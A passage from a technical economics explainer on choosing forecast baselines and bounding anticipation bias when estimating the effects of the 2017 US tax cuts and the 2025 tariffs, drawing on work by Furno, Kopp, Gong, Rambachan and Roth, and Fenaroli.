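Her estimate is the gap, G = β − p·b + ε, so it misses the true effect by −p·b + ε. Let σ be the typical size of ε (the square root of its average square). If ε averages zero, and leaving behavioural anticipation aside, the expected squared error of her estimate is

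E[(G − β)²] = (p·b)² + σ²

An earlier forecast is usually less contaminated by expectations of the reform, but its forecast error is larger. Because both are squared, a small bias matters little beside a large forecast error. Contamination of 0.2 points adds 0.04, while a typical forecast error of 2 points adds 4.

### How forecast errors grow with the horizon

Reifschneider and Tulip (2017), in *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, measured how wrong the main American forecasters were between 1996 and 2015. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of growth over the four quarters of a year give the most complete series. Applied to 2018, their typical errors were:

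| When the staff forecast 2018 growth | Typical error at that distance (points) |
|---|---|
| Summer 2016 | 2.18 |
| Late 2016 | 2.24 |
| Early 2017 | 2.20 |
| Spring 2017 | 2.06 |
| Summer 2017 | 1.93 |
| Late 2017 | 1.75 |
| Early 2018 | 1.54 |
| Summer 2018 | 1.19 |
| Late 2018 | 0.79 |

Forecast errors fall quickly during the year being forecast, but at longer horizons they level off at about 2 points. Growth varied by about 1.8 points from year to year, so the longest-range forecasts were no better than guessing the average. Using a forecast from summer 2016 instead of summer 2017 therefore adds only a quarter of a point to the error.

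The errors of the Survey of Professional Forecasters also shrink as the forecast period gets closer. For average growth in the following year, they were 1.87 points in first-quarter surveys, 1.77 in the second quarter and 1.58 in the third. For growth in a single quarter, *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Stark 2010) finds errors of 1.40 to 1.92 points for the current quarter and 1.78 to 2.18 points four quarters ahead, depending on which version of the GDP data is used. The panel predicted the government's first estimate better than the later, revised figures, so an evaluator who uses revised data should allow for a larger σ.

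Much of the growth in forecast errors at longer horizons comes from recessions. Economists at BNP Paribas (FXStreet, 2022) find that, outside recessions, the panel's errors are about the same at every horizon.

Switching forecasters does little to reduce σ. Reifschneider and Tulip find that forecasters' typical errors differ by only one or two tenths of a point and are highly correlated, with correlations usually between 0.85 and 0.98. An evaluator can therefore choose a forecaster based on its policy assumption and lose almost no accuracy.

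Revenue forecasts are less accurate for years further ahead. CBO's *Additional Information About the Effects of Public Law 115-97 on Revenues* gives the agency's average absolute error since 1982 as 2.2% for the current year, 5.0% for the next and 10.1% for the sixth. If errors follow a bell curve, the 5.0% corresponds to a σ of roughly 6.3%. CBO's June 2017 forecast of fiscal 2018 revenue was a next-year forecast, so an average miss would be about $165 billion of the roughly $3.3 trillion in federal revenue. *The Economic Effects of the 2017 Tax Revision* (Gravelle and Marples, 2019) reports CBO's estimate that the TCJA reduced revenue that year by $163 billion.

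Errors for a single tax can be much larger. In April 2018, with less than half of the fiscal year left, CBO projected $243 billion in corporate tax revenue. The government collected $205 billion, 16% less. Total revenue came within 0.2% of the projection only because individual income tax receipts were higher than expected.

### When the older forecast is the worse choice

Suppose an evaluator of 2018 growth can use a forecast from summer 2016 that is free of expectations about the reform, or one from summer 2017 that includes 0.2 points of its expected effect. With the Federal Reserve staff's errors, the expected squared errors are

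Summer 2016: 0² + 2.18² = 4.75

Summer 2017: 0.2² + 1.93² = 3.76

The newer forecast is better even though it is biased. The older one would be better only if expected reform accounted for more than √(2.18² − 1.93²), or about 1.0 point, of the newer one. That is two and a half times what the IMF's whole assumed package added to its forecast for the year.

Taken too far, this reasoning can favor a forecast that is useless for measuring the reform's effect. A forecast from the day after the law passed might include the entire expected effect, say 0.4 points. That adds only 0.16 to the squared error, and σ is smaller than before, so the formula ranks this forecast above both of the others. But the gap would then include none of the reform's effect. An evaluator who looked at no data and guessed that the reform did nothing would do better still, with a squared error of 0.16. When σ is several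 times as large as the effect, no choice of date gives a precise estimate, and the formula mostly favors forecasts with a small σ. The cleaner forecast may then be the better choice if it is only slightly less accurate, because an evaluator can show readers the size of σ but usually can't show them the contamination.

Older forecasts are more often the better choice when a study covers many reforms. Averaging the gaps from 20 reforms with unrelated forecast errors cuts the error variance σ² to a twentieth, but it doesn't reduce contamination that always goes in the same direction. In the example, the older forecasts become the better choice once the newer ones contain more than about 0.23 points of expected reform, compared with 1.0 for a single reform.

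The best forecast date also depends on how much the reform affects the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters gave a 50% chance to a reform they expected to cut corporate tax revenue by 30%. Their forecast is then 15% too low as an estimate of revenue without the reform. If the standard deviation of the forecast error, σ, is 20% for that forecast and 23% for an older one made before anyone expected the reform, the expected squared errors are 15² + 20² = 625 and 23² = 529, so the older forecast is better.

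### Furno's uncertainty bands

Furno estimates σ from forecasters' past errors. For economy-wide outcomes, he uses the SPF panel's and CBO's errors over 2011–2018, and for corporations, share analysts' errors over 2011–2017. He places a bell curve over each error and adds the curves to get a smooth distribution from a few errors. He sets the width of the curves with a standard formula, Silverman's rule of thumb. He then draws a band around the forecast that covers 68% of the distribution.

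Even if the reform had no effect and forecasters were as accurate as before, the outcome would fall outside such a band about one time in three, so an outcome just outside it is weak evidence of an effect. A 95% band would be about twice as wide.

Furno's sample is short and contains no recession, whereas the errors that Reifschneider and Tulip report include the financial crisis of 2007–2009. If Furno uses one summer forecast a year, each band is based on seven or eight errors. With the SPF's third-quarter error of 1.58 points, a 68% band around the August 2017 forecast of 2.4% runs from 0.8% to 4.0%. If the typical error in calm years were 0.6 points (an invented figure), the band would run from 1.8% to 3.0%. Actual growth of 2.9% lies inside both bands. Furno concludes that the response of output, consumption, employment and total investment is not clearly distinguishable from forecast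 uncertainty. A longer sample that included a recession would widen the bands, which would strengthen that conclusion and weaken any claim that a gap is too large to be chance.

One argument for using calm years is that the evaluator knows no recession struck in 2018, so errors from recession years exaggerate the noise in this gap. But a forecaster in 2017 didn't know that. If she gave a 10% chance to a recession that would reduce growth by 4 points, she lowered her forecast by 0.4 points. Without a recession, growth then exceeds the forecast by 0.4 points, which the evaluator could mistake for an effect of the tax cut.

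Including 2018 in the sample creates a different problem, because the error for 2018 is the gap that the band is used to judge. Suppose the typical error in the other seven years is 1 point and a reform produces a gap of 3 points in 2018. Adding that year raises the typical error to 1.41, which widens the band by about 40% and makes the reform's effect look less unusual. This hardly matters for GDP, since the gap from the August forecast is only half a point. For outcomes with large gaps, Furno would do better to stop at 2017, as he does for corporations.

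We cannot tell from past forecast errors how much of the reform's expected effect a forecast already included. If the August forecast included 0.2 points from expected tax cuts, the whole band around it is 0.2 points too high, and a better estimate of the band's width would not correct this.

### Four candidate dates for the TCJA

An evaluator of 2018 growth could use a forecast from before the November 2016 election or from the spring, summer or autumn of 2017. The IMF published one in each period. The errors below come from Federal Reserve staff forecasts and are a guide to accuracy at each lead time.

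| IMF forecast | Growth forecast for 2018 (%) | Outcome gap (points) | Likely contamination (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | 2.1 | 0.8 | Less than 0.05 | 2.18 |
| April 2017 | 2.5 | 0.4 | About 0.4 | 2.06 |
| July 2017 | 2.1 | 0.8 | Close to zero | 1.93 |
| October 2017 | 2.3 | 0.6 | Close to zero | 1.93 |

The October 2016 forecast is almost free of expectations about the tax cut, but IMF staff made it without knowing that growth would pick up in 2017. The April 2017 forecast is a poor choice because it is less accurate than the later ones and includes an assumed tax cut in full.

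For a panel that doesn't state its assumptions, summer 2017 is a sensible compromise. Furno chose it because the betting odds of a tax cut were low, and a forecast from then is also more accurate than an earlier one. By November, the SPF panel knew more about the economy, but most private forecasters expected a tax cut within months. If that expectation added 0.3 points to their forecasts, the expected squared error is 0.3² + 1.75² = 3.15, compared with 3.76 for a summer forecast to which it added 0.2 points. The November forecast has the lower expected error, but 0.3 points would be most of the effect that many forecasters expected from the law.

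The IMF's October 2017 forecast, which Kopp and colleagues use, assumes unchanged policies, so it has the accuracy of a late forecast but is little affected by expectations of the reform. In general, the best baseline is the latest forecast that leaves out the reform, provided that people had not yet changed their behaviour enough to distort the data it uses.

### Other events in the gap

Whichever of the four dates the evaluator chooses, the gap includes the effect of the Bipartisan Budget Act, which raised government spending and became law on 9 February 2018. No forecaster in 2017 could have known its terms. A forecast late enough to include the Act would also include the TCJA.

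A researcher can instead subtract an estimate of the other policy's effect. CBO put the effect of the two spending laws of early 2018 at 0.3 points. Subtracting that from the IMF's October gap of 0.6 points leaves 0.3, the same as CBO's estimate for the TCJA. Typical forecast errors are nearly 2 points, so the match is probably luck.

The effects of the two laws are harder to separate for investment. Kopp and colleagues find that firms' expectations of future demand explain nearly all of the growth in business investment after 2017. Tax cuts for households and the new government spending both raised that demand, so a firm that bought machines to meet it was responding to both laws.

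Gravelle and Marples choose a much later date. They start from CBO's April 2018 growth forecast of 3.3%, which already allows for the spending laws, and subtract the 0.3 points that CBO attributed to the TCJA. Actual growth was 2.9%, close to the resulting 3.0%, which they interpret as evidence of a small effect. This method keeps the spending laws from contributing to the gap between forecast and actual growth, but any error in CBO's estimate of the TCJA's effect carries over into the result. The 3.3% also compares fourth quarters, whereas the 2.9% compares whole years. The comparison can therefore cast doubt on an effect of several points, but it is too imprecise to confirm or rule out an effect of a few tenths of a point.

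Oil prices are a reason to prefer a later forecast. They had begun to rise by the autumn of 2017, so forecasters could then allow for part of the increase that summer forecasts had missed. Higher prices encourage drilling, which counts as investment in structures, but structures make up only about 20% of business investment. Kopp and colleagues find that the oil industry contributed little to the rest, so oil can't explain most of the investment gap. Higher oil prices could raise or lower GDP, because they also leave households with less to spend on other things.

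Some events may have hidden part of the reform's effect. Gravelle and Marples note that the 2018 tariffs may have slowed growth. CBO makes the same point about tax revenue and concludes that it can't separate the TCJA's effect on revenue from the effects of everything else that changed.

### Baseline dates for the 2025 tariffs

Evaluators of the 2025 American tariffs chose several dates. *An Unchanged Outlook Masks Complex Forces as the Policy Landscape Shifts* (2025) compares the IMF's forecasts from October 2025, when most of the outcomes were still unknown, with those from October 2024, before Trump won his second term. The later forecasts have world output about 0.2% lower by the end of 2026. The IMF calls the earlier ones "pre-policy-shift forecasts". They also predate most of the buying ahead of the tariffs, which Frankel's *Why didn’t Trump’s tariffs crash the economy in 2025?* dates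 from the November election.

The drawback is that a year of other news also affects the comparison. Gourinchas (2025), the IMF's chief economist, lists a boom in AI investment, a weaker dollar and German government spending among the forces that supported growth, while stricter immigration policy reduced the American labour supply (*Global Economic Outlook Shows Modest Change Amid Policy Shifts and Complex Forces*). He warns against concluding from the small downgrade that tariffs had little effect. For the same reason, the 0.2% is not an estimate of the tariffs' effect.

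The Bank of Canada's *Monetary Policy Report* for October 2025 compares its outlook with the January forecast because January was the last report with a central forecast. Uncertainty about American trade policy had led the Bank to publish only scenarios in April and July. In October, it expected Canadian GDP to be 1.5% lower by the end of 2026 than it had forecast in January.

CBO also compared against its January 2025 baseline, in two ways. In June, CBO (2025) estimated that the tariffs imposed between 6 January and 13 May would reduce deficits, before interest costs, by $2.5 trillion over 2025–2035. It added only the tariffs to its January projections, so the figure depends on CBO's estimate of the tariffs' effects, not on how the economy turned out. In September, it lowered its growth forecast for 2025 from 1.9% to 1.4% and raised its forecast for 2026 from 1.8% to 2.2%, as The Independent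 (2025) reports. Those revisions combine the effects of the tariffs and the year's other policy changes, according to CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*.

A forecast from April 2025 would be a particularly bad baseline. Gopinath and Neiman, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), explain that prices rose less than many April forecasts implied largely because the government imposed much smaller tariffs than it had announced. An evaluator who subtracted such a forecast from actual inflation could get a negative number and conclude that tariffs had lowered prices.

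The 2025 tariffs were also a series of changes with different dates. In *Detecting Tariff Effects on Consumer Prices in Real Time*, the Federal Reserve economists Minton, Ray and Somale (2026) list 26 tariff changes between February and November 2025. One raised the rate on many Chinese goods by 125 percentage points in April, and another cut it by 115 points five weeks later. A forecast made during this series comes before some of the changes and after others. The economists therefore compare the prices of goods that the tariffs affected a lot with those of goods they affected less, instead of using a forecast. They find that sellers had passed on the full dollar cost of the tariffs after about seven months. Their method leaves out any effect common to all goods.

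For GDP, the choice of date may not matter much. Brookings' *Tariffs in 2025* (2026) summarises work by Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, who used a model to estimate that the tariffs' effect on the American economy was between a gain of 0.1% and a loss of 0.13%. Even a forecast from early 2025 would typically be off by more than ten times as much.

The choice is less clear for inflation. Minton and colleagues estimate that the tariffs raised consumer prices excluding food and energy by 0.8%, and typical errors in inflation forecasts are only about 1 point. An evaluator could use Federal Reserve officials' projections for 2025 from September 2024 or from December, when some officials had begun to include tariffs and the median had risen by 0.4 points. Reifschneider and Tulip put the average error in consumer price forecasts for the following year at 1.05 points in the third quarter and 0.98 in the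 fourth. The December projection is therefore the better baseline unless expected tariffs account for more than √(1.05² − 0.98²), or about 0.38 points, of the 0.4-point increase.

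## Putting bounds on the remaining bias

Even a well-chosen forecast may include some of the reform's expected effect, and an evaluator can rarely find out exactly how much. But she can work out how far this could have biased her estimate, and how much bias would overturn her conclusion.

### The estimates for the TCJA

Kopp and colleagues find that business investment in 2018 was 4.7% above the IMF's autumn 2017 forecast. Over the four quarters of the year, investment grew by 7.0%, 3.5 percentage points more than forecast, and GDP growth was 0.7 points above forecast (0.6 if whole years are compared). Kopp and colleagues compare these gaps with the results of seven studies of post-war American tax changes. Scaled to the size of the TCJA, the results imply that the law should have added 0.9 to 1.8 points to GDP growth in 2018, with an average of 1.3, and 3.4 to 7.2 points to investment growth,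 with an average of 5.2. The GDP gap is below its range and the investment gap is near the bottom of its range, so Kopp and colleagues conclude that investment fell short of what past tax cuts would suggest.

Furno's estimates for the economy as a whole are also modest and hard to tell apart from forecast error, but he finds a larger response among corporations. In a sample of about 800 mostly large corporations, which account for a quarter of business investment, investment was well above share analysts' forecasts. Their pre-tax profits were close to forecast, while after-tax profits and payouts to shareholders were much higher. Corporate tax revenue fell by about 75% in 2018, excluding tax on earnings that companies brought home from abroad. Including that tax, it fell by 31%, according to Treasury data that Kopp and colleagues cite. The 75% is approximate because Furno doesn't observe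 the excluded tax and estimates it by assuming a rate of 15%.

Some of these estimates need little or no correction for forecasters' expectations. The IMF's autumn forecast assumed unchanged policies, and Furno's revenue forecast comes from CBO, which had to leave out the TCJA. Furno had no analysts' forecasts for share buybacks, which drove the rise in payouts in 2018, so he extended their recent growth rate. The forecasts most at risk of this bias are those of private panels and share analysts. Kopp and colleagues report that private panels' forecasts give similar gaps to the IMF's, so the examples below treat Kopp and colleagues' figures as if they came from a panel.

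### Dividing by 1 − p, or adding what forecasters included

Apart from noise, the true effect is β = G + p·b. If forecasters knew the true effect, b equals β and the formula becomes β = G / (1 − p), so an evaluator can correct the gap G using only the enactment probability p. If she instead knows the amount forecasters had included, p·b, she can add it to the gap.

| | Raw gap | Divided by 1 − 0.3 | Divided by 1 − 0.76 | Raw gap plus 0.2 points |
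|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment in 2018 (%) | 4.7 | 6.7 | 19.6 | – |
| GDP growth in 2018 (points) | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The 0.3 is the betting market's probability from summer 2017, and the 0.76 is the share of Bloomberg's economists who expected tax cuts, which is not really a probability. The 0.2 is the median effect on 2018 growth among the economists who had allowed for an effect, so the corrected effect on growth is at most about 0.9 points. These calculations combine figures from different forecasters, so they illustrate the two methods rather than provide new estimates of the TCJA's effect.

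For GDP, the two corrections nearly agree when p is 0.3 but differ by two points when p is 0.76. Dividing by 1 − p uses the outcome to infer what forecasters believed. If the effect was 2.9 points and p was 0.76, forecasters had already included 2.2 points of growth from the tax cut. Private forecasts for 2018 were about 2.4%, so forecasters would have had to expect almost no growth without the tax cut.

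The same check works for investment. Dividing the 3.5-point gap in investment growth by 0.24 gives an effect of 14.6 points, of which forecasters would have included 11.1. But they forecast growth of only about 3.5%, so they would have had to expect investment to shrink by 7.6% without a tax cut, after it had grown by 6.3% in 2017. With p at 0.3, the implied growth without a tax cut is a believable 2.0%. Surveys of firms also make a very large effect hard to accept. In one that Kopp and colleagues cite, only 11% of firms said the TCJA had led them to speed up investment.

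Dividing also enlarges parts of the gap unrelated to anticipation. Kopp and colleagues assume that the spending law of February 2018 added 0.2% to GDP. No 2017 forecast included that law, so an evaluator should subtract its effect before dividing. With p at 0.3, this lowers the corrected effect on growth from 1.0 points to 0.7. She can't subtract random forecast error this way. Dividing by 0.24 makes that error four times as large, while adding p·b leaves it unchanged.

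Dividing by 1 − p can be badly wrong when percentages are large. Suppose Furno had measured the 75% fall in corporate tax revenue against a panel's forecast. With p at 0.3, dividing by 0.7 would give a fall of 107%, which is impossible. The error arises because the 75% is a share of the forecast, which the expected reform has already lowered. If revenue would be $100 billion without the reform, and forecasters see a 30% chance of an 81% fall in revenue, they forecast $75.7 billion. Actual revenue of $19 billion is 75% below that forecast, but the reform's true effect is a fall of 81%. For the investment gap, the exact calculation gives 6.9% instead of 6.7% when p is 0.3, but 23% instead of 19.6% when p is 0.76.

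An evaluator should add p·b whenever forecasters have said what they included. If she has a value for p but no evidence about b, she can divide by 1 − p instead, but she should check what growth this implies without the reform.

### Reporting a range

When neither p nor b is certain, the evaluator can calculate the effect for several plausible values of each. For GDP growth in 2018, starting from the gap of 0.7 points:

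| Believed effect b (points) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 1.3 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.48 |

The first two believed effects are estimates that forecasters published after the law passed, and the third is the average from the historical studies. The whole table gives a range of 0.7 to 1.5 points.

Some combinations in the table are much less plausible than others. A forecaster who gave a tax cut a 60% chance and expected it to add 1.3 points would have raised her forecast by 0.78, nearly four times the median in the Bloomberg poll. If the evaluator accepts that panels had included at most 0.2 points, she can drop the two highest results, which narrows the range to between 0.7 and 0.9. She should report both ranges and her evidence for the narrower one, so that a reader who distrusts the poll can use the wider one.

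The true effect could be smaller than either range allows if forecasters had included the higher interest rates that investors expected from a tax cut but had included little of its stimulus. Neither range includes random forecast error, which for GDP is much larger than either correction.

### How much contamination would overturn the conclusion

An evaluator can ask how much contamination would make her conclusion false. This amount is the conclusion's breakdown value. She then needs to judge only whether the forecast could have contained that much, rather than estimate how much it did contain.

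She has to define "modest" before she can calculate a breakdown value for the conclusion that the TCJA's aggregate effect was modest. The historical studies offer two natural thresholds, since the effect could be called modest if it was below their average prediction or if it was below their lowest. The second column of results removes the effect of the 2018 spending law, which Kopp and colleagues estimate at about 0.2 points for GDP and 0.5 for investment.

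| Conclusion about growth in 2018 | Breakdown value (points) | Breakdown value without the spending law (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The TCJA added less than 0.9 points to GDP growth (lowest prediction) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The TCJA added less than 1.3 points to GDP growth (average prediction) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| The TCJA added less than 5.2 points to investment growth (average prediction) | 1.7 | 2.2 |

Anticipation is unlikely to overturn the conclusion that GDP grew by less than past tax cuts predict on average. For that to happen, forecasters would have had to include at least 0.6 points of growth from the expected tax cut in their forecasts. The whole tax package in the IMF's April 2017 forecast added only 0.4 points.

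The claim that the effect was smaller than even the lowest prediction is less certain. Without allowing for the spending law, 0.2 points of contamination would overturn it, and some panels may have included that much. Allowing for the law raises the breakdown value to 0.4 points, which is as much as the IMF's figure for the whole package.

For investment, the evaluator knows much less about what forecasters had included. If they gave the reform a 33% chance of passing and judged its effect correctly, correcting for anticipation would raise the 3.5-point gap to the average prediction of 5.2. The betting market put the probability at 30%. Removing the spending law's effect raises the required probability to about 42%. Kopp and colleagues attribute 1.3 points of the 2.2-point shortfall to companies' greater market power and 0.4 to policy uncertainty, leaving 0.5 unexplained. An evaluator who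 found the same shortfall using a panel's forecast would also have to consider anticipation, which could account for the unexplained part if the panel had included half a point of extra investment growth.

Furno's claim that the response is hard to distinguish from forecast error has a different breakdown value. Growth in 2018 was 0.5 points above the SPF's August forecast. If the panel's typical error is about 1.6 points, contamination would have to reach 1.1 points before the corrected gap fell outside a 68% band. If the typical error in calm years is 0.6 points (an invented figure), contamination of 0.1 points would be enough. An evaluator should therefore settle the width of the band before worrying about small amounts of anticipation.

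Anticipation threatens Furno's finding that corporations responded more than the economy as a whole much less. Analysts' forecasts of corporate investment followed the betting odds, while GDP forecasts barely moved. Correcting both estimates for anticipation would therefore probably raise the corporate one more and widen the difference.

Conclusions about the direction of an effect are also safer than conclusions about its size. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, considers anticipation equal to a share k of the true effect. If nothing else biases the estimate, the true effect is the estimate divided by 1 − k. As long as k is below one, this correction changes the size of the estimate but not its sign. For example, if a tax cut is estimated to have had a modest positive effect, anticipation of this kind could mean that the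 true effect was not modest, but it would still be positive.

### Gong's bounds when some people anticipate

Most formal methods for bounding anticipation belong to difference-in-differences studies, which subtract the change in an unaffected control group from the change in the group that a reform affected. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (Gong, 2022) studies the case with one period before the reform and one after. Some members of the affected group anticipate the reform and change their behaviour in the first period, but the evaluator can't tell which ones.

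Let μ be the true effect, τ the early effect on the people who anticipate, and a their share of the affected group. The usual estimate is then

m = μ − a·τ

This has the same form as G = β − p·b, but a is the share of people who act early and not a probability. Gong makes three assumptions:

- The two groups would have changed by the same amount if there had been no reform and no anticipation. Economists call this parallel trends.
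- The share who anticipate is at most π, a limit that the evaluator chooses.
- The early effect is no larger than the true effect. For example, someone who sells a house because she expects prices to fall has no reason to accept less than the price after the fall.

If the early effect and the true effect have the same sign, a·τ is between zero and π·μ. The estimate m is then between (1 − π)μ and μ, so the true effect is between m and m / (1 − π). If the signs are opposite, the true effect is between m / (1 + π) and m. For example, with an estimate of 4 and a limit π of one half, the true effect is between 4 and 8 if the signs are the same, and between 2.7 and 4 if they are opposite.

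Gong applies the second range to an early retirement programme for teachers in Illinois in the 1990s. An earlier study found that the programme did not harm pupils' test scores, and may have raised them. But teachers who expected to retire early may have worked less hard beforehand, which would have lowered scores before the programme began and made the later improvement look too large. For reading scores across all grades, the estimate of 0.009 becomes a range of 0.006 to 0.009. Gong also calculates a breakdown value, the share of anticipating teachers at which the gain in eighth-grade reading stops being statistically significant, which is about 70%.

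The arithmetic also works without a control group if the evaluator replaces parallel trends with the assumption that the forecast would have been right on average had nobody expected the reform. She then replaces π with p, the highest enactment probability she considers plausible. If the believed effect is between zero and the true effect, β is between G and G / (1 − p). With p at 30%, the range for investment is 4.7% to 6.7%.

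The limit on the early effect is the hardest assumption to carry over to forecasts. The house seller would lose money by overreacting, but a forecaster can easily expect a reform to have a larger effect than it does. If she might expect up to twice the true effect, the upper bound becomes G / (1 − 2p), or about 11.8% for investment. If p could also be as high as one half, there is no upper bound.

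Gong's basic bounds also fail when people only shift activity from one period to another. In the earlier example, firms postpone 4 of their investment and the reform adds 5, so investment rises from 96 to 109. If a control group stays at 100, the estimate is 13, and Gong's range for opposite signs runs from 6.5 to 13, which excludes the true effect of 5. The early effect of 4 is smaller than the true effect, as Gong requires, but the postponement also raises investment after the reform. Gong notes that nothing more can be concluded in such cases without further assumptions. Investors who delay selling shares until a tax cut shift activity in this way, so an evaluator of capital gains revenue should not rely on these bounds.

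Another problem is that a group used as a check on a national reform may have wrongly expected to benefit from it. Gong allows for this by assuming that a known share of the people who expect to benefit are mistaken. If one in five is mistaken, the range of 4 to 8 becomes 3.6 to 6.7. The raw estimate then falls inside the range, so the evaluator can no longer treat it as the smallest possible effect.

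### Limits on how far trends can differ

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, relax the assumption that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the reform. They split each estimate into the reform's effect and a difference in trends that would have existed anyway. They assume the effect is zero before the reform, so the evaluator can observe the difference in trends in that period. She then limits how much larger that difference could be after the reform.

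One way to bound the remaining bias is to assume that the difference in trends from one period to the next is at most M̄ times the largest such difference before the reform. Suppose the estimated effect in the first period is 3, and the two groups' trends never differed by more than 1 before the reform. If M̄ is one, the true effect is between 2 and 4. If M̄ is three, it is between 0 and 6, so three is the breakdown value for the conclusion that the reform had a positive effect.

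Rambachan and Roth apply this limit to France's 2009 cut in value-added tax on sit-down restaurants, from 19.6% to 5.5%. An earlier study had compared restaurants' profits with those of other service firms and found a large increase. The conclusion that profits rose in 2009 holds, after allowing for sampling error and differences in trends, until M̄ reaches about two. But France was in recession that year, so restaurants could have diverged from other firms by more than usual. An M̄ of one is enough to overturn the conclusion for the average effect over four years, because differences in trends accumulate.

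The other way is to limit how much the slope of the difference in trends can change from one period to the next. This suits gradual changes better than sudden shocks. Rambachan and Roth use it to study laws that required American school districts to bargain with teachers' unions. The original estimates suggest that women who attended school under these laws were less likely to work as adults. But women's employment was already falling before the laws. If that trend would have continued in a nearly straight line without them, the estimated effect becomes positive.

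Neither limit applies directly to a forecast of the whole economy, because there is no control group whose trend could differ. Rambachan and Roth mention a related idea from Manski and Pepper, who limit how much a single group's average outcome can change over time. A forecaster can similarly limit the surprise in the reform year to M̄ times the largest past forecast error. If that error was 1 point, the GDP gap of 0.7 no longer rules out a zero effect once M̄ reaches 0.7. This limits ε, the other surprises in the gap, but not contamination. Rambachan and Roth's method assumes no anticipation, so if people had already reacted to the reform, an evaluator would mistake their reaction for a difference in trends.

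### Allowing for anticipation and different trends together

Fenaroli allows both assumptions to fail at once. The true effect is the usual estimate, plus the effect of anticipation just before the reform, minus the difference in trends afterwards. Movement before the reform could come from either source, so the more the evaluator attributes to anticipation, the less she has to attribute to a difference in trends.

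Suppose the estimate is 5, the affected group had already gained 2 on the control group just before the reform, and M̄ is one. The range depends on how much of that early gain was anticipation:

| Part of the early gain due to anticipation | Part due to a difference in trends | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 to 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 to 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 |

An evaluator who knows that some anticipation took place can get a narrower range than if she assumes there was none. If she doesn't know how much anticipation there was, she can calculate the breakdown value of M̄ for each possible amount. The resulting line, which Fenaroli calls the breakdown frontier, separates the combinations of anticipation and M̄ under which the conclusion holds from those under which it fails.

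The date a government announces a reform can help bound the amount of anticipation. Nobody could have reacted before the announcement, so any relative movement between the groups before then is a difference in trends. Fenaroli assumes that the difference in trends between the announcement and the start of the reform is no larger than the largest difference before the announcement. Under this assumption, if the groups diverged by at most 1 before the announcement and by 3 between the announcement and the start of the reform, anticipation accounts for between 2 and 4.

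Fenaroli uses this method to study Medicare Part D, which added prescription drugs to the American public health insurance programme for older people. It became law in December 2003, and coverage began in January 2006. Fenaroli compares people aged 65 to 70 with people aged 60 to 64 and finds signs that the older group spent less on drugs while waiting for coverage, which would make the later increase look too large. This makes the conclusion that coverage raised spending less robust, but it still holds if the difference in trends after coverage began is no larger than the largest difference before.

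An evaluator without a control group can adapt this method to a series of forecasts. For the TCJA, the November 2016 election could serve as the announcement, because few people expected a large tax cut before it. Suppose a panel had never changed its growth forecast for 2018 by more than 0.2 points between surveys before the election, and then raised it by 0.4. If ordinary economic news still moved the forecast by no more than 0.2 points in either direction, the expected reform contributed between 0.2 and 0.6 points to the increase.

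The same calculation shows how much bias can remain even when forecasts stay flat. If the panel leaves its forecast unchanged in the first survey after the election, the expected reform could have raised the forecast by up to 0.2 points while bad economic news lowered it by the same amount. After three such surveys, the bias could be as large as 0.6 points in either direction. That is enough to overturn the conclusion that the TCJA added less to GDP growth than past tax cuts predict on average, unless the evaluator first removes the effect of the 2018 spending law.

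## Baselines built to exclude the reform

An evaluator who doesn't trust an ordinary forecast can look for a baseline built to exclude the reform. This usually removes forecaster anticipation. Behavioural anticipation is harder to remove because people who acted early have already changed the data that any baseline starts from.

### Forecasts with and without the policy

Some forecasters publish two forecasts of the same outcome, one with the reform and one without it. The difference between them is b, the effect the forecaster believes the reform would have, which an evaluator otherwise has to guess. If the forecaster also publishes a probability-weighted headline forecast, the evaluator can calculate p, the probability the forecaster gave the reform. For example, if forecast growth is 2.0% without the reform and 2.8% with it, and the headline is 2.24%, then p is 0.24 / 0.8, or 30%. To estimate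 what the reform did, the evaluator subtracts the forecast without the reform from the actual outcome.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of 22 April 2025 comes close to providing such a pair. According to its foreword, the IMF (2025) had nearly finished its projections when President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country on 2 April. Staff discarded the projections and, in less than ten days, did work that usually takes over two months. The IMF (2025) replaced its normal baseline with a "reference forecast" based on what it knew by 4 April. The first chapter, the IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2025), also presents two alternatives to this forecast.

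| IMF forecast of world growth | Tariffs included | 2025 (%) | 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 update | None of the new ones | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Pre–April 2 | Announced from 1 February to 12 March | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Reference | Announced by 4 April | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Post–April 9 | Announced by 14 April | About 2.8 | About 2.9 |

For the April tariffs, the pre–April 2 forecast is the natural baseline. Its cutoff was late March, so staff presumably made most of it before the announcement, even though they published it 20 days later.

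The choice of baseline forecast can change the estimated effect of the tariffs. Xu (2025) reports in *Flash* that the IMF raised its forecast for 2025 world growth to 3.2% that October, when most of the year was over. If growth came in at that rate, it would match the pre–April 2 forecast but exceed the reference forecast by 0.4 points. Measured against the reference forecast, the tariffs would appear to have raised world growth. The gap of zero from the pre–April 2 forecast would not prove that the tariffs had no effect, since other forces supported growth that year.

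The 0.4-point difference between the IMF's two April forecasts also reflects changes other than the 2 April tariffs, so it isn't the IMF's estimate of their effect. The reference forecast includes the car tariffs of 26 March, which the earlier one omits, and it assumes lower oil prices and more uncertainty. Some of these differences are consequences of the announcement. For example, the foreword links the sharp fall in oil prices to weaker demand. Such consequences belong in an estimate of the whole episode's effect, but an evaluator would have to remove them to isolate the effect of the duties.

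Comparisons with the last row are even harder. In *Global Prospects and Policies*, a slide presentation of the chapter, Igan (2025) labels the pre–April 2 and reference forecasts "bottom-up" and the post–April 9 forecast "model-based". The latter also leaves out the market turmoil and treats the tariffs as permanent, so its difference from the others reflects changes in method as well as policy.

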